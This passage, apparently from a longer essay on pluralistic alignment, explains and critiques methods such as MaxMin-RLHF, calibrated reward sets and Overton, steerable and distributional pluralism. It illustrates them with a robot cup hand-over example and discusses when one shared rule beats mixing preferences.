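*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds this protection into the training of language models. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best explains all of that person's choices. It then updates each reward model using the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It trains the language model by repeatedly finding the group that gets the lowest reward and improving the model for that group.

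The first test of this method used film reviews and simulated annotators, 80% of whom preferred positive text and 20% short text. Training on one pooled reward made the reviews positive but long, while the new method made them both positive and short. Those preferences were compatible, but a hand-over can't be both fast and slow, so a policy that protects the two people in the minority must serve the other eight less well.

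In another test, they trained a single reward model on two groups with opposing preferences and varied the groups' sizes. When the groups were equal, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, its accuracy on their choices fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained a larger language model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won in three tests, each with a different pair of groups.

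| Training | Test 1, groups A and B | Test 2, groups A and B | Test 3, groups A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, group B outnumbered ten to one | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| Protecting the worst-off group | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |

The second row is a fairer comparison than the first, because the new method learned its rewards from equal numbers of people in each group. The gains over the second row are smaller, between about one and eight points, and with only 50 test prompts, the smallest could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and real people are probably harder to sort into groups.

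The method also needs several reward models and repeated rounds of training. *MPO* (2025) says that this takes a lot of computation and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

### Keeping a set of rewards

Another approach is to keep several rewards and give each a weight. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a set of rewards that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that its weights match people's choices. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, the rewards that favour that answer should have 80% of the weight. For the hand-overs, a reward for moving fast with weight 0.8 and a reward for being gentle with weight 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated.

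Finding a perfect set can be computationally intractable, but a fairly small one comes close. If we picked 25 people at random and weighted their rewards equally, the average squared error in the shares would be at most 0.01, or roughly ten percentage points in a typical comparison. However, if 1% of people held a particular view, a random 25 would include nobody with that view about 78% of the time, and leaving it out would hardly affect the average error.

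Halpern and colleagues don't need to know who gave which answer, but without that information they can't tell which views belong together. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example with four responses, which I will call A, B, C and D.

Suppose everyone prefers responses A and B to C and D, half of the people prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D. Comparisons of two responses, or rankings of three, look the same whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D or prefer D to C. A calibrated set could therefore contain a combination of views that nobody holds. In a simulation with three or more groups, sorting people by single comparisons did no better than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues' program could sort people because it was given data showing which choices came from the same person.

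Halpern and colleagues also want to keep extreme or undesirable rewards out of the set. They give each reward a disagreement score, which is how often it contradicts a randomly chosen person, and prove that removing the rewards with very high scores does limited damage to the calibration.

This repeats the earlier mistake. If hand-over speed is the only question, the reward for moving fast contradicts people 20% of the time and the reward for being gentle contradicts them 80% of the time. Removing every reward that scores more than three times the lowest possible score would remove the gentle one from a perfectly calibrated set, because its score is four times the lowest. The score measures how unusual a view is, which is a poor guide to whether the view is harmful.

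### Offering, steering and sampling

A team with several rewards still has to decide what the machine does with them. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of pluralism:

- Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that people consider acceptable at a given time.
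- Steerable pluralism follows a particular perspective or set of values when someone asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

A chatbot can describe several views in one reply, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do so. A robot can hand over a cup in only one way at a time, so the closest it can come is to offer a choice beforehand. Steering would mean storing the person's answer or providing a switch. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also treats personalisation as a kind of steering. The 80–20 mixture is the distributional form of pluralism.

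Each form leaves a decision to the designers. They have to decide which answers are reasonable, and presenting a weak view beside a strong one can create a false balance. They also have to decide which perspectives a user may select, and broad categories can turn into stereotypes. For example, a robot that is gentle with everyone over 70 would annoy those who are in a hurry. For the distributional form, they have to choose the population, such as the demonstrators or the people receiving the cups.

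Asking people which options they find acceptable, instead of which they like best, can show that they disagree less than their votes suggest. Suppose people accept any hand-over they value at 0.5 or more. Then all ten accept the gentle one, but only eight accept the fast one.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Malaysia in which three people judged each of three chatbot responses to 107 prompts about local issues. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a response that most judges accepted.

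The participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses independently at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses by chance. The figure is therefore good evidence that people often accept several answers, but it doesn't show that the answers reflect different cultural viewpoints. To show that, Chua and colleagues rely on the participants' written reasons.

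### When one rule is better

Mixing can also produce behaviour that nobody wants. If the robot chose between fast and gentle at every step of a twenty-step hand-over, it would keep to one style throughout only about 1% of the time. Choosing randomly once per hand-over would keep the style consistent, but the person still wouldn't know which style to expect. Sorensen and colleagues note that randomness is undesirable when a system's behaviour needs tight control.

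Sometimes people need a shared rule more than the rule they prefer. Suppose delivery robots pass each other in a corridor, and 80% of demonstrators keep right while 20% keep left. If each robot copies these proportions independently, two robots that meet will choose conflicting sides 32% of the time. Even the people who keep left would probably rather have every robot keep right. The final policy then gives their demonstrations zero weight because a shared rule prevents collisions, even though keeping left would have worked just as well if everyone had agreed on it.

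A team can choose one rule and still acknowledge that people disagreed. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling but also publish the dissenting judges' opinions. A robotics team could likewise save the recordings of people who keep left and note why the policy doesn't follow them. If the robots later move to a building where people walk on the left, the team will still have the data.

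### Leaving harmful conduct out

Some preferences shouldn't influence the policy at all. Suppose an eleventh person joins who values a dropped cup at 1 and either hand-over at 0, while nobody else gets anything from a dropped cup. A robot that protects the worst-off person would drop the cup about 42% of the time. A robot that maximises the average would still always move fast, but a strong enough wish for dropped cups could outweigh everyone else's interests. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

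Copying the population's proportions doesn't solve the problem because, as Sorensen and colleagues note, a common view can also be harmful. They suggest first limiting the answers to reasonable ones, and they allow designers to add safety restrictions. For the robot, this would mean ruling out deliberate drops before combining people's preferences.

Excluding the eleventh person is a value judgment, even though almost everyone would agree with it. A low skill score would be the wrong way to record that judgment, because the person may drop cups with great precision. The score could also fail to exclude them, because a skill-weighting method can give a consistent minority full weight when there are many possible actions. If most demonstrators behaved harmfully, the method would probably rate them as the experts.

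Recording the decision separately lets others challenge it. If the team notes that it excluded deliberate drops because they break cups and scald people, others can check that reason. To exclude gentle hand-overs in the same way, the team would have to explain whom they harm. Giving all three people an expertise score of zero would hide the difference between the one who breaks cups on purpose and the two who are careful with them.
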